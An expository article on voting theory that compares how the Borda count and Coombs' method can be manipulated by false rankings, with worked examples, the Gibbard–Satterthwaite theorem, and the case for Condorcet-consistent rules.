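# Strategic voting under the Borda count and Coombs' method, and the case for Condorcet-consistent rules

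## Points, last-place eliminations and head-to-head majorities

The Borda count and Coombs' method each elect one winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. The Borda count gives candidates points for their place on each ballot and elects the one with the highest total. Coombs' method removes the candidate whom the most voters rank last, then repeats the count with the rest. Jean-Charles de Borda described his count in the eighteenth century, and the psychologist Clyde Coombs published his method in 1964. Both rules use the bottom of the ballot as well as the top, so a voter can sometimes get a better winner by ranking a strong rival lower than they honestly would. Voting theorists disagree about how serious this problem is. Some take it as a reason to prefer rules that elect any candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, an idea that goes back to the Marquis de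 Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent.

### Rules that award points

A ranking lists all the candidates from best to worst without ties, and a sincere ballot is a ranking that matches the voter's true preferences. A positional rule, also called a scoring rule, assigns a fixed number of points to each place, never more to a lower place than to a higher one, and elects the candidate with the highest total. Plurality, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, is the positional rule that gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place. With m candidates, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Antiplurality, or veto, gives 1 point for every place except last, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins.

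Take an election with 100 voters and three candidates, the 45-40-15 election:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A > B > C |
| 40 | B > A > C |
| 15 | C > B > A |

A first place earns 2 Borda points and a second place earns 1. B has 40 first places and 60 seconds, for 140 points. A has 45 firsts and 40 seconds, for 130, and C has 15 firsts and no seconds, for 30, so B wins. Plurality would have elected A, and antiplurality would have elected B, whom nobody ranks last.

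A candidate's Borda total is also the sum of its votes in all its head-to-head contests, because each ballot gives it one point for every candidate ranked below it. In this election, 55 voters prefer B to A and 85 prefer B to C, so B's total is 140. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses this identity to explain how Borda and Condorcet disagreed. Condorcet counted how many contests a candidate won, while Borda also considered the margins.

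### Coombs' method and other eliminations

Coombs' method repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, recounting the ballots after each elimination with that candidate removed. Definitions differ on when to stop. In one version, the count ends as soon as a candidate has more than half of the first places, a provision known as the majority stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (2019) define the method this way. In the other version, used by Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* and by Durand (2026) in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, eliminations continue until one candidate is left.

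In the 45-40-15 election the choice of version makes no difference, because no candidate starts with more than 50 first places. C has 85 last places and is eliminated. The 15 ballots that ranked C first now read B > A, so B beats A by 55 to 45.

Coombs' method can eliminate a candidate whom a majority of voters rank first, unless it includes a rule that such a candidate wins immediately. Suppose 26 voters rank A > B > C, 25 rank A > C > B and 49 rank B > C > A. With the majority rule, A wins immediately with 51 first places. Without it, A is eliminated first, because A has 49 last places to C's 26 and B's 25, and B then beats C by 75 to 25.

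Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012), in *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, constructed elections in which the two versions diverge later in the count. A small example of their construction has nine voters and six candidates (a, b, c and three minor ones). Three voters rank a first, b fifth and c last. Three rank b first, a second and c last. The other three rank c first, b second and a third. The minor candidates fill the remaining places in rotating order, so they share their last places equally. In the first round c has six last places and is eliminated. Now b stands first on six of the nine ballots and wins under the version that stops at a majority. If the count continues, b has three last places against two for each minor candidate, so b is eliminated and a wins. Any published figure for "Coombs" therefore needs a note saying which version the researchers used.

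Coombs' method is an elimination rule, though lists of voting systems often class it as positional because each round is an antiplurality count. Green-Armytage and colleagues distinguish the two classes and pair their rules. With three candidates, they give a first place 1 point, a last place 0, and a second place any value in between. Each value yields one positional rule, which elects the top scorer, and one elimination rule, which drops the bottom scorer and recounts with the remaining candidates.

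| Value of a second place | Elect the top scorer | Drop the bottom scorer, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plurality | Instant runoff |
| ½ | Borda count | Baldwin |
| 1 | Antiplurality | Coombs, without the majority stop |

Of the rules in the right-hand column, most readers will know instant runoff, also called ranked-choice voting or the alternative vote. It removes the candidate with the fewest first places until someone has a majority. In the 45-40-15 election, C is eliminated with 15 first places and B wins the final, again by 55 to 45. In *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, Grofman and Feld (2004) told supporters of instant runoff that they ought to know about Coombs' method, and compared rules on their treatment of Condorcet winners and losers, resistance to strategy, and simplicity.

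A candidate who wins each of two districts under a positional rule also wins when officials pool the ballots, because the points add. Coombs' method, which eliminates candidates instead of adding points, lacks this property, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. In a district of ten voters, three rank A > B > C, three B > C > A, three C > A > B and one C > B > A. A has the most last places, four, and is eliminated, and B beats C by 6 to 4. In a second district of five voters, two rank A > B > C and three rank B > A > C, so B wins there too. When officials pool the fifteen ballots, C has the most last places and is eliminated, and A beats B by 8 to 7.

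### Head-to-head majorities

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate by a majority in one-on-one comparisons. In the 45-40-15 election that is B, who beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 85 to 15. With sincere votes, B therefore wins on points, by elimination and head to head, and the example is useful partly because this result is uncontroversial.

The rules do not always agree so neatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with 21 voters and four candidates:

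| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C > D |
| 5 | A > C > B > D |
| 7 | B > D > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > D > A |

Plurality elects A, with eight first places, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to C's 38, and instant runoff also elects B. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Coombs' method elects C here because it first eliminates A, which has 13 last places, and C then has 11 of the 21 first places.

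A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Neither version of Coombs' method is Condorcet-consistent, although the method succeeds in the earlier example with 21 voters. Suppose that, in an election with 100 voters, 21 rank A > B > C, 19 A > C > B, 11 B > A > C, 11 C > A > B, 19 B > C > A and 19 C > B > A. A beats both rivals by 51 to 49 but has 38 last places, against 32 for C and 30 for B, so Coombs' method eliminates A in the first round.

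No positional rule is Condorcet-consistent either. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, A has 31 first places and 39 seconds, while B has 39 firsts and 31 seconds. A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily. But any points scale that gives more for a first place than a second puts B ahead of A, and a scale that gives the same for both leaves them tied.

There may also be no Condorcet winner. Green-Armytage, in *Voting methods*, gives a case with 100 voters: 35 rank A > B > C, 33 rank B > C > A and 32 rank C > A > B. Majorities prefer A to B (67 to 33), B to C (68 to 32) and C to A (65 to 35), which forms a majority cycle. Every Condorcet-consistent rule needs some way of dealing with such cycles, and these rules differ from one another only in how they do so.

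Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda total, recomputes the totals among the rest, and repeats. Nanson's rule removes every candidate whose Borda total is below the average in each round. (Some authors also remove a candidate exactly at the average.) Baldwin's and Nanson's rules never eliminate a Condorcet winner, because a candidate's Borda total is the number of votes it gets across all its head-to-head contests. With n voters and m remaining candidates, the average total is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its total is above average in every round and never the lowest. In the example with 21 voters, the average is 31.5. Nanson's rule removes A and D together, with 24 and 20 points, and C then beats B, although B had the highest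 Borda total.

Three further rules use the sizes of the head-to-head results instead of Borda totals. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. Ranked pairs takes the results in order from the most lopsided to the closest, keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept, and elects the candidate with no defeat among the kept results. Schulze's rule compares chains of results, such as A over B and B over C, and rates each chain by its weakest link. The winner is a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. With three candidates, the three rules pick the same winner, as Green-Armytage and colleagues note. In the cycle above, the closest result is C's 65 to 35 win over A, so setting it aside makes A the winner.

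Baldwin's and Nanson's rules can elect different winners even with three candidates. If 44 voters rank A > B > C, 22 rank B > C > A and 34 rank C > A > B, the Borda totals are 122, 88 and 90. Nanson's rule removes B and C together and elects A. Baldwin's rule removes only B, and C then beats A by 56 to 44.

### Kinds of strategy

Most strategy on a ranked ballot consists of moving a candidate down or up. Green-Armytage takes a voter whose true order is R > S > T. To help R, the voter can bury S by submitting R > T > S, which ranks a strong rival below a candidate the voter likes less. To stop T, the voter can compromise by submitting S > R > T, which ranks an acceptable candidate above a preferred one. Burying S risks electing T, and compromising on S risks defeating R when R could have won.

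Compromising is familiar from plurality elections, where supporters of a minor candidate vote for whichever of the two leaders they prefer. It also happens under instant runoff. In another of Green-Armytage's examples, 36 voters rank Right > Center > Left, 15 rank Center > Right > Left, 15 rank Center > Left > Right, and 34 rank Left > Center > Right. Center is eliminated first, with 30 first-place votes, and Right wins. If five of the Left voters rank Center first, Left is eliminated instead and Center beats Right, a result all five prefer.

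Truncation means leaving one or more candidates unranked, and a bullet vote ranks only one. Green-Armytage treats all unranked candidates as tied for last in head-to-head counts, so if a voter prefers S to T but ranks neither, the ballot counts for neither against the other. Under a points rule, the effect of truncation depends on how officials treat the blank places.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports an argument by Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees that "sincere" manipulation is no cause for moral worry, since a voter who supports a compromise candidate still votes for someone they prefer to the likely winner. The argument does not excuse burying, in which a voter ranks a candidate above one they like more.

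One voter rarely decides a large election, so most comparisons of voting rules consider manipulation by groups. Coalitional manipulation occurs when a group changes its ballots, with all other ballots fixed, and so elects a candidate whom every member prefers to the sincere winner. Durand interprets it as a vulnerability before the election and as a source of regret afterwards for people who voted honestly. The definition favors the manipulators because it lets the group be any size and know every other ballot, and it assumes that the voters harmed by the manipulation do not react.

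### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no voting rule meeting certain conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full, can entirely remove the incentive to vote strategically. The rule must take one ranking from each voter, accept every possible combination of rankings, and always name exactly one winner, which in practice requires a tie-break. Each of at least three candidates must be able to win under some set of ballots, and there must be no dictator, a voter who always gets their favourite among the possible winners. Under any such rule, there is at least one set of true preferences at which a single voter can get a winner they strictly prefer by submitting a false ranking.

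Voting is proof against strategy only in narrow cases. With two candidates, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The same holds for rules that pick the median position, provided all voters' preferences fit a single left-right line, with each voter liking candidates less the further they are from the voter's own ideal point. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also proof against strategy, but Green-Armytage and colleagues find that it does very badly at choosing the candidate with the most total benefit to voters. None of these options helps in an ordinary election among three or more candidates. The theorem applies to the Borda count, both versions of Coombs' method, instant runoff and all six Condorcet-consistent rules once they have a tie-break.

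Manipulability is therefore no objection to the Borda count in particular. But the theorem guarantees only that each rule can be manipulated in at least one case, and rules may differ enormously in how easily voters can find such cases, how often they arise, and who wins when voters exploit them. In the 45-40-15 election, for example, A's 45 supporters can take the victory from B by submitting false rankings under the Borda count and Coombs' method, but not under instant runoff. To eliminate B in the first round of an instant runoff, they would have to give C more first places than B's 40. That would take at least 26 of their votes and leave A with at most 19, so A would be eliminated instead.

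## Worked examples of false rankings under the Borda count

In the 45-40-15 election, B wins a sincere Borda count with 140 points to A's 130 and C's 30. The 45 voters who rank A > B > C can change the result while keeping A first. Each of them who submits A > C > B instead moves one point from B to C. Ten such ballots produce a tie between A and B at 130, and eleven leave B with 129, so A wins. If all 45 bury B, the totals are A 130, B 95 and C 75. Any number from 11 to 45 therefore works, so A's supporters need no careful coordination as long as everyone else votes sincerely.

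A candidate whom a majority ranks first can still lose to false rankings. The University of Fribourg's *La pensée politique francophone*, a lecture course on French political thought, has an example in which 13 voters rank A > B > C and 8 rank B > A > C. On a scale of 3, 2 and 1 points, A wins with 55 to B's 50. If the 8 falsely rank A last, A falls to 47 and B wins. B would also win if only 6 of them did so.

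In *On elections by ballot*, the memoir he published in 1784, Borda worked out how many votes in an ordinary plurality election guarantee that a candidate would also win on points. He took the worst possible ballots for a candidate A, on which all of A's supporters rank the same rival B second and everyone else ranks B first and A last. The same ballots result when B's supporters bury A, so his answer also shows how large a majority is safe from burying. With E voters, m candidates and y first places for A, A has y(m − 1) points and B has y(m − 2) + (E − y)(m − 1). A is ahead only if y is greater than E(m − 1)/m, which means more than two thirds of the voters with three candidates and more than three quarters with four. In the Fribourg example, A would have needed 15 first places.

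### Extra candidates

The threshold rises with the number of candidates, m, because burying has a larger effect. A voter who moves a rival from second place to last takes m − 2 points from that rival and gives one point to each candidate the rival drops below. If the rival leads by D points, more than D/(m − 2) voters must do this to overturn the lead.

Suppose ten more candidates enter the 45-40-15 election, and every voter ranks all ten below A, B and C without changing the order of those three. The sincere totals of A, B and C each rise by 1,000, so B still leads A by 10 points, 1,140 to 1,130. But an A supporter who buries B in last place now takes 11 points from B instead of one, so a single such voter can make A the winner by 1,130 to 1,129.

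De Grazia (1953), in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, a translation of Borda's memoir with a commentary, saw a related defect. Each extra candidate makes a first place worth less relative to a second, so he expected rival factions to take a vital interest in how many candidates stood. (They may also want to add candidates similar to their own, which is a separate problem.)

### When both sides bury

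B's supporters can do to A what A's supporters do to B. The totals in the original three-candidate election are then as follows.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | 130 | 140 | 30 | B |
| 11 A supporters bury B | 130 | 129 | 41 | A |
| All 45 A supporters bury B | 130 | 95 | 75 | A |
| All 40 B supporters bury A | 90 | 140 | 70 | B |
| Both groups bury | 90 | 95 | 115 | C |

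In the last row C wins, although 85 of the 100 voters rank C last.

Retaliation does not help B's supporters, so the prospect of this outcome may not deter A's supporters from burying B, even though they like C least. Once all 45 A supporters have buried B, B has 95 points, and B's own 40 supporters cannot add to that because they already rank B first. The other 205 points are split between A and C, so one of them must have at least 103 and beats B. A still wins if up to 27 of B's supporters bury A. If 28 or more do, C wins, which is worse for them than A, so their best reply is to vote sincerely and accept A's win.

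The reverse also holds. If B's 40 supporters all bury A, A's supporters cannot raise A above 90 points and can only choose between B and C. Each camp does best when it alone buries, and both get their worst result when both do, which game theorists call a game of chicken. A camp that is sure the other has committed to burying has a reason to hold back, because otherwise C wins. But each camp also has a reason to commit first, and with a secret ballot neither can check what the other has done. So fear of C looks like a weak deterrent, and when it fails, C wins even though most voters wanted C least.

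Extra candidates make such an accident easier. With three candidates, C can win only if at least 71 of the 85 A and B supporters bury the rival candidate, but 17 are enough once the ten newcomers are on the ballot. If nine A supporters move B to last place and eight B supporters move A to last place, all keeping the other candidates in the same order, C wins with 1,047 points to A's 1,042 and B's 1,041.

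C's supporters, who prefer B to A, offer B a better defense than retaliation does. After 11 A supporters have buried B, just two C supporters can restore B's win by submitting B > C > A, which lifts B to 131 points. If all 45 A supporters bury B, C's supporters and B's supporters have to act together. When all 15 C supporters rank B first and 21 B supporters rank A last, B wins with 110 points to A's 109 and C's 81. The majority that prefers B to A can thus save B, but it needs false ballots of its own and some warning that A's supporters will bury B.

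### Compromising

When C's supporters move B into first place, they are compromising. Voters can also have a reason to compromise when everybody else is sincere. Take the majority cycle from the previous section, with 35 voters for A > B > C, 33 for B > C > A and 32 for C > A > B. The Borda totals are A 102, B 101 and C 97. B's supporters cannot close the one-point gap between A and B, because they already give B the maximum and A nothing. But if six of them submit C > B > A, C wins with 103 points to A's 102 and B's 95, and the six get their second choice instead of their last.

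Compromising is less of a problem under the Borda count than under plurality. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) compared eight rules and found that plurality creates incentives to compromise most often. He also found that the Borda count frequently creates incentives for burying, to which plurality is immune.

### How one voter can find a winning false ballot

A voter who knows every other ballot does not have to search through all possible rankings. The procedure is short:

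1. Add up the points that each candidate gets from everyone else.
2. Put the favorite first.
3. Fill the remaining places with the other candidates in rising order of those points, so that the strongest rival comes last.

If the favorite wins with this ballot, the voter submits it. If not, no ballot the voter could cast would elect the favorite, so the voter repeats the procedure for their second choice and continues down the list until they reach the candidate who would have won anyway. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure greedy because it makes the best available choice at each step and never revises an earlier one.

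Two small elections in Macmillan's *An Introduction to Manipulability*, a textbook chapter, show how a voter constructs a false ranking. Each has two voters and four candidates, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. In one, the first voter's true ranking is A > B > C > D and the second voter submits B > C > A > D, so B beats A by 5 points to 4. If the first voter only moves B to the bottom and submits A > C > D > B, A and C tie at 4. The greedy ballot avoids the tie by ranking the other candidates in reverse order of their points from the second voter, who gives D none, C two and B three. The first voter therefore submits A > D > C > B, and A wins with 4 points to 3 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D. To make A win outright, the first voter has to reverse the order of C and D as well as rank B last.

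In the other election the first voter has the same true ranking, but the second submits C > D > B > A, and C wins with 4 points. The first voter applies the procedure to A and gets the ballot A > B > D > C, which leaves all four candidates tied at 3. Applying it to B instead gives B > A > D > C, and B wins with 4 points. On this ballot the voter has compromised by raising B to first and buried C by moving it to last.

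An exchange argument shows that the greedy procedure finds a ballot that elects the favorite whenever one exists. Suppose a successful ballot ranks X above Y, although X has more points than Y from the other voters. Swapping the two lowers X's total and gives Y the points that X received from this ballot. Because Y has fewer points from the other voters, Y's new total is below X's old total, which was already too low to beat the favorite. The favorite therefore still wins. Repeating such swaps turns any successful ballot into the greedy one, so the greedy ballot also succeeds.

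Several voters can use the same procedure in turn, each counting the false ballots already planned. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with five candidates in which four sincere voters all rank the fifth candidate last, and the other four candidates have 10 points each. Four manipulators each rank the fifth candidate first and reorder the rest as the totals change, bringing all five candidates to 16 points. A favorable tie-break then elects the candidate every sincere voter ranked last. Three manipulators would not be enough, because their candidate would have 12 points and the other four would have 58 in total, so at least one of them would have more than 12. The procedure can require one manipulator more than the minimum, but finding the minimum is harder.

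Nobody in a large election knows every other ballot, but the order in the third step depends only on which candidates are popular, and voters can get a rough idea of that from a poll. The crude version, which ranks the favorite first and the main rival last, takes no calculation.

### The remark about honest men

Writers on the Borda count often quote Borda's supposed reply to the objection that voters could rank their favorite's strongest competitor last: "My scheme is intended only for honest men." This account of the remark appears in a history of voting theory in revolutionary France published by the Mathematical Association of America.

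Borda may well have made the remark, but the evidence is thin. The MAA history cites Jean Mascart's 1919 study of Borda, published 120 years after Borda's death. Davies and colleagues quote the remark secondhand, and the University of Fribourg course gives a French wording without a source. De Grazia drew on Mascart for much of his history but does not repeat the remark. Borda's memoir contains neither the remark nor any discussion of insincere ballots.

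Better evidence that voters did what the objection describes comes from France's National Institute, which had replaced the royal academies. In 1795 the Institute adopted Borda's method for electing members on the recommendation of Pierre Daunou, a historian and statesman who later turned against the method. In a passage that the University of Fribourg course quotes, Daunou wrote that electors at the Institute had helped their preferred candidate by deliberately putting his most formidable rivals at the end of their lists. He gave no count of how often this happened, but he knew the Institute's elections well and had proposed the method.

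In March 1800, Napoleon Bonaparte, whom the Institute had elected under Borda's method, asked for a review of its balloting, and Daunou carried it out. According to the MAA history, the Institute still used Borda's method for some elections afterwards. In *Daunou's Voting Rule and the Lexicographic Assignment of Priorities*, Barberà, Bossert and Suzumura (2021) describe Daunou's own proposal as electing the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it removes any candidate who loses to every other candidate and holds a plurality vote among the rest.

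### Preferences under which the Borda count is strategy-proof

If we cannot assume that voters are honest, limiting the rankings they can hold might still prevent strategic voting. In *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi worked out which sets of rankings ensure that no single voter can ever gain from a false ballot, whatever the tie-breaking order. They considered only sets in which every candidate comes first in at least one ranking, since otherwise a set can be safe for trivial reasons, such as containing only one ranking.

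The only such sets consist of one ranking and its cyclic shifts, which come from repeatedly moving the bottom candidate to the top. Starting from A > B > C > D, the shifts are D > A > B > C, C > D > A > B and B > C > D > A.

These sets work because, for any two candidates, all rankings in the set that put the first above the second do so by the same number of places. The three rankings in the majority cycle above form such a set. Six of B's supporters wanted C to overtake A, and achieved this by submitting C > B > A, which is not in the set. Besides their sincere ranking, B > C > A, the only ranking in the set that puts C above A is C > A > B. Switching to it gives C and A one extra point each per ballot, so C stays five points behind.

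The protection therefore depends on restricting the ballots as well as the preferences. If voters who truly held these three rankings could submit any ballot, the six could still elect C.

The sets are also small. Each contains only as many rankings as there are candidates, which is three of the six possible rankings with three candidates, four of 24 with four, and ten of more than 3.6 million with ten. By comparison, the left-right line on which median rules are strategy-proof allows eight rankings with four candidates. Each ranking belongs to exactly one set.

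If the tie-breaking order is fixed in advance, a few other sets of rankings are also safe from manipulation. Barbie and colleagues give one with four candidates: A > B > C > D, B > A > D > C, C > D > A > B and D > C > B > A. This set is safe if ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate, but it is no larger than the cyclic sets. Barbie and colleagues conclude that the Borda count "fares poorly" on strategic manipulation.

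With three candidates, the safe sets, on which the Borda count is strategy-proof, are the same sets of rankings that can produce majority cycles. The rankings in the 45-40-15 election do not all belong to one safe set, because the only safe set containing A > B > C also contains B > C > A and C > A > B, and the other 55 voters hold neither of those rankings.

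## Worked examples of false rankings under Coombs' method

Coombs' method removes whichever candidate has the most last places, so burying a rival works only if the rival ends up with more of them than anyone else. This is hard to arrange in the 45-40-15 election. B starts with no last places, while C has 85 and A has 15. Each A supporter who submits A > C > B instead of A > B > C moves one last place from C to B. With 42 such ballots, C still has 43 last places to B's 42, so C goes out and B beats A by 55 to 45, as in the sincere count. With 43, B has 43 last places to C's 42, so B goes out first and A beats C by 85 to 15.

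The plan therefore needs 43 of A's 45 supporters, whereas under the Borda count 11 were enough. If three of them refuse or misunderstand the plan, it fails, but this leaves them no worse off because B wins as before.

If all 45 A supporters bury B, B's supporters cannot take those last places away. If 31 or more of them put A last in return, A goes out first, and C then beats B by 60 to 40. C's supporters can rescue B, but only by ranking their own favorite last. If six of them submit B > A > C, C has 46 last places to B's 45, so C goes out and B beats A. Those six voters then get their second choice instead of their third.

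### Extra candidates divide the last places

The five-candidate election has two major candidates, A and B, and three minor ones, c, d and e. Of its 100 voters, 48 rank A first and B second, 49 rank B first and A second, and 3 rank c first, B second and A third. The voters disagree about which minor candidate is worst, so 33 or 34 of them rank each minor candidate last. If everyone votes sincerely, c, d and e are all eliminated before A or B, and B beats A by 52 to 48.

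Now suppose 26 of A's supporters move B to last place. B then has 26 last places and the three minor candidates have 25, 25 and 24, so B is eliminated first. The 49 voters who ranked B first now have A on top, and A wins with 97 first places. Stopping the count when a candidate has a majority of first places would not change the result, because B started with only 49 of the 100.

The general condition takes one line of algebra. Let there be n voters and m candidates, two of them major, and let k voters bury the same major candidate. That candidate has k last places. If the other n − k fall evenly on the m − 2 minor candidates, each of those has (n − k)/(m − 2). Burying works when k is greater than this, which rearranges to

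k > n/(m − 1).

The threshold is a quarter of the voters with five candidates and an eleventh with twelve. Avoiding a tie sometimes takes one more voter, because the number of last-place votes must be whole.

The Borda count is even more vulnerable to strategic voting in the same election. With points from 4 to 0, the sincere totals are 345 for A and 349 for B. Each A supporter who buries B takes three points from B, so if two do so, B falls to 343 and A wins. The next table keeps the groups of 48, 49 and 3 voters and changes only the number of minor candidates, with voters splitting last places among the minor candidates as evenly as possible.

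| Candidates | A supporters who must bury B under Borda | Under Coombs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Impossible |
| 4 | 3 | 34 |
| 5 | 2 | 26 |
| 12 | 1 | 10 |

With c as the only minor candidate, A's supporters cannot succeed under Coombs' method. Even if all 48 rank B last, the 49 B supporters still rank c last, so c is eliminated. Each added candidate spreads the last-place votes that protect B across more candidates. Durand also finds that Coombs' method becomes easier to manipulate as candidates are added, though with a different model of voters and the version of the method without the majority stop.

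The result depends heavily on the even split of last places. If everyone outside A's camp ranks e last, e has at least 52 last places and is eliminated first, however many A supporters bury B. A widely hated candidate thus protects the others from elimination in the first round. Several obscure candidates may not, because they split the last places, so a party planning to bury its main rival would want some on the ballot and could recruit them.

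B's supporters can use the same fact to defend themselves. Suppose all 49 submit B > A > c > d > e, whatever they think of the minor candidates. Even against 48 buriers, e is eliminated first with at least 49 last places, followed by d and then c, and B beats A by 52 to 48. B's supporters don't have to lie about A or B. But against all 48 buriers the defense works only if all 49 take part, and they have to agree on the order beforehand.

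### What the majority stop changes

In a slightly different election, 51 voters rank B first and A second, 49 rank A first and B second, and the minor candidates again share the last places. B has a majority of first places, so with the majority stop B wins before last places are counted. Without it, 26 A supporters can still bury B, eliminate B in the first round and elect A.

The version without the stop can even eliminate a candidate whom 90% of voters rank first. Suppose there are twelve candidates, and 90 voters prefer A, then B, while 10 prefer B, then A. If the ten falsely rank A last and the ninety spread their last places evenly among the ten minor candidates, A has ten last places and each minor candidate has nine. A is eliminated despite having 90 first places, and B wins. Anyone proposing Coombs' method for real elections would be unwise to leave out the stop.

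The stop also makes it easier to defend a candidate who is just short of a majority. In the five-candidate election, if two of c's three supporters rank B first, B has 51 first places and wins at once, however many A supporters have buried B. Without the stop, those two ballots would not help, since B's last places would remain.

The stop does not always make a result harder to change. In their paper on elimination rules, Davies and colleagues counted how many extra voters a candidate's backers would have to bring in for that candidate to win, and proved that the stop can raise or lower this number by any amount. In the nine-voter election from the first section, a's backers need no extra voters without the stop, but with it they need three to deny b a majority. The stop lowers the number in an election with twenty voters, where ten rank a first and b second, ten rank b first and a last,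 and ten minor candidates rotate through the remaining places. With the stop, one new voter who ranks a first gives a 11 of 21 first places, and a wins. Without it, a has ten last places and each minor candidate has one, so a is eliminated first unless new voters bring some minor candidate's total up to ten. That takes at least nine new voters, even if ties are broken in a's favor.

### When both sides bury

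If all 48 A supporters in the five-candidate election put B last and all 49 B supporters put A last, A goes out first with 49 last places. Because A's supporters ranked the minor candidates directly below A, B gains no first places and stays at 49. B still has 48 last places and goes out next, under either version. One of the minor candidates then wins. If it is d or e, all 100 voters sincerely prefer both A and B to the winner.

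Without the majority stop, this accident needs only 26 buriers from each camp, assuming the minor candidates share the other last places evenly in each round. One major candidate is eliminated first, which leaves the other with 71 first places. The second is still eliminated next, because it has 26 last places and no minor candidate has more than 25. With the stop, the second major candidate would win immediately with its 71 first places, and a minor candidate can win only if at least 47 voters from each camp bury.

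Under Coombs' method with the stop, B's supporters can save B by burying A, which they could not do under the Borda count. If 26 A supporters bury B and 27 B supporters bury A, A is eliminated first and B wins with 71 first-place votes. A's camp could respond with 28 buriers, and B's camp with 29. Each side gains by burying in slightly larger numbers than the other, until both reach 47 and a minor candidate wins. A camp that expects any burying and cannot see the other's numbers has a reason to recruit well beyond 26 buriers.

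### The single-peaked theorem

The best argument for Coombs' method is Grofman and Feld's proof that it always elects the Condorcet winner if voters rank sincerely and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on one left-right line so that, on either side of their favorite, each voter likes candidates less the farther away they are.

On such a line, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favorite. The proof that Coombs' method never eliminates this candidate has two cases.

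1. Other candidates stand on both sides of the Condorcet winner. A voter's last choice is always at one end of the line, so nobody ranks the Condorcet winner last.
2. The Condorcet winner is at one end. More than half of the voters prefer this candidate to the nearest neighbor, and on a single-peaked line only voters whose favorite is the end candidate can do so. All of them rank the opposite end last, so the candidate there has a majority of the last places and goes out.

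Removing a candidate leaves the remaining preferences single-peaked, so the same argument applies in every round. Stopping when a candidate has more than half of the first places does not change the winner, since that candidate is the Condorcet winner.

Instant runoff offers no such guarantee. Grofman and Feld give an example with voters spread evenly from 0 to 100 and candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. The candidate at 50 is the Condorcet winner and has the most first places, about 21 percent. Instant runoff first removes the two candidates at the ends, whose votes go to their neighbors at 29 and 71. Those two then have about 39.5 percent each, so the central candidate is eliminated next. Under Coombs' method, no voter ranks the central candidate last until only two candidates remain, so it reaches the final pair and wins as the Condorcet winner.

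The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Grofman and Feld acknowledge that when candidates differ along two dimensions, Coombs' method can remove a Condorcet winner who also has the most first places. They expect the method to succeed when voters are single-peaked only on balance, meaning that the rankings left after exact opposites cancel are single-peaked. The first section's example, in which Coombs' method removes the Condorcet winner A with 38 last places, is a counterexample. There, 19 voters for A > C > B cancel 19 for B > C > A, and 11 for B > A > C cancel 11 for C > A > B. The 19 for C > B > A cancel all but two of the 21 for A > B > C, and those two are single-peaked because their rankings are identical. Coombs' method still removes A because it counts the last places in the cancelled rankings, even though those rankings have no net effect on head-to-head contests.

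Burying breaks the assumption that ballots are single-peaked. The sincere ballots in the 45-40-15 election are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, so B has no last places. A voter who submits A > C > B puts the middle candidate last, which no single-peaked voter on that line would do sincerely. Once 43 A supporters do this, B beats A by 55 to 45, A beats C by 85 to 15, and C beats B by 58 to 42 on the submitted ballots. This is a majority cycle, so those ballots have no Condorcet winner. By the theorem, Coombs' method works very well when voters on a line are honest, but that guarantee does not hold when they vote dishonestly.

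Grofman and Feld concede this when they compare the method with instant runoff. They follow a 1984 study that Coombs co-wrote on ballots from the American Psychological Association. On this account, strategy under instant runoff means persuading some of B's supporters to vote for D, to help B by changing who is eliminated early. Under Coombs' method, voters only have to lower the candidate who most threatens their favorite. Grofman and Feld call this a more "natural" misrepresentation and think it is probably more likely in practice.

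Instant runoff is easier to manipulate than the concession suggests, although the concession is fair about burying. Supporters of a weak candidate can compromise under instant runoff, as the Left voters did in the first section when they ranked Center first. This is no more complicated than putting a rival last.

### Failures with sincere ballots

Away from a single line, Coombs' method can go wrong without any strategy. Electowiki's *Coombs' method*, a page on a wiki about voting systems, reproduces two elections with 45 voters from a 2013 paper by Dan Felsenthal and Nicolaus Tideman. In this one the method misses the Condorcet winner:

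| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | B > C > D > A |
| 7 | A > C > D > B |
| 7 | B > C > A > D |
| 6 | A > D > B > C |
| 6 | D > A > B > C |
| 4 | C > A > D > B |
| 3 | A > C > B > D |
| 3 | B > A > C > D |

A beats B by 26 to 19, C by 25 to 20 and D by 30 to 15. Coombs' method eliminates D first because it has the most last places, with 13 to C's 12, B's 11 and A's 9. A then has 22 first places, one short of a majority. It also has the most last places, with 16 to C's 15 and B's 14, so it is eliminated next. B then beats C by 31 to 14.

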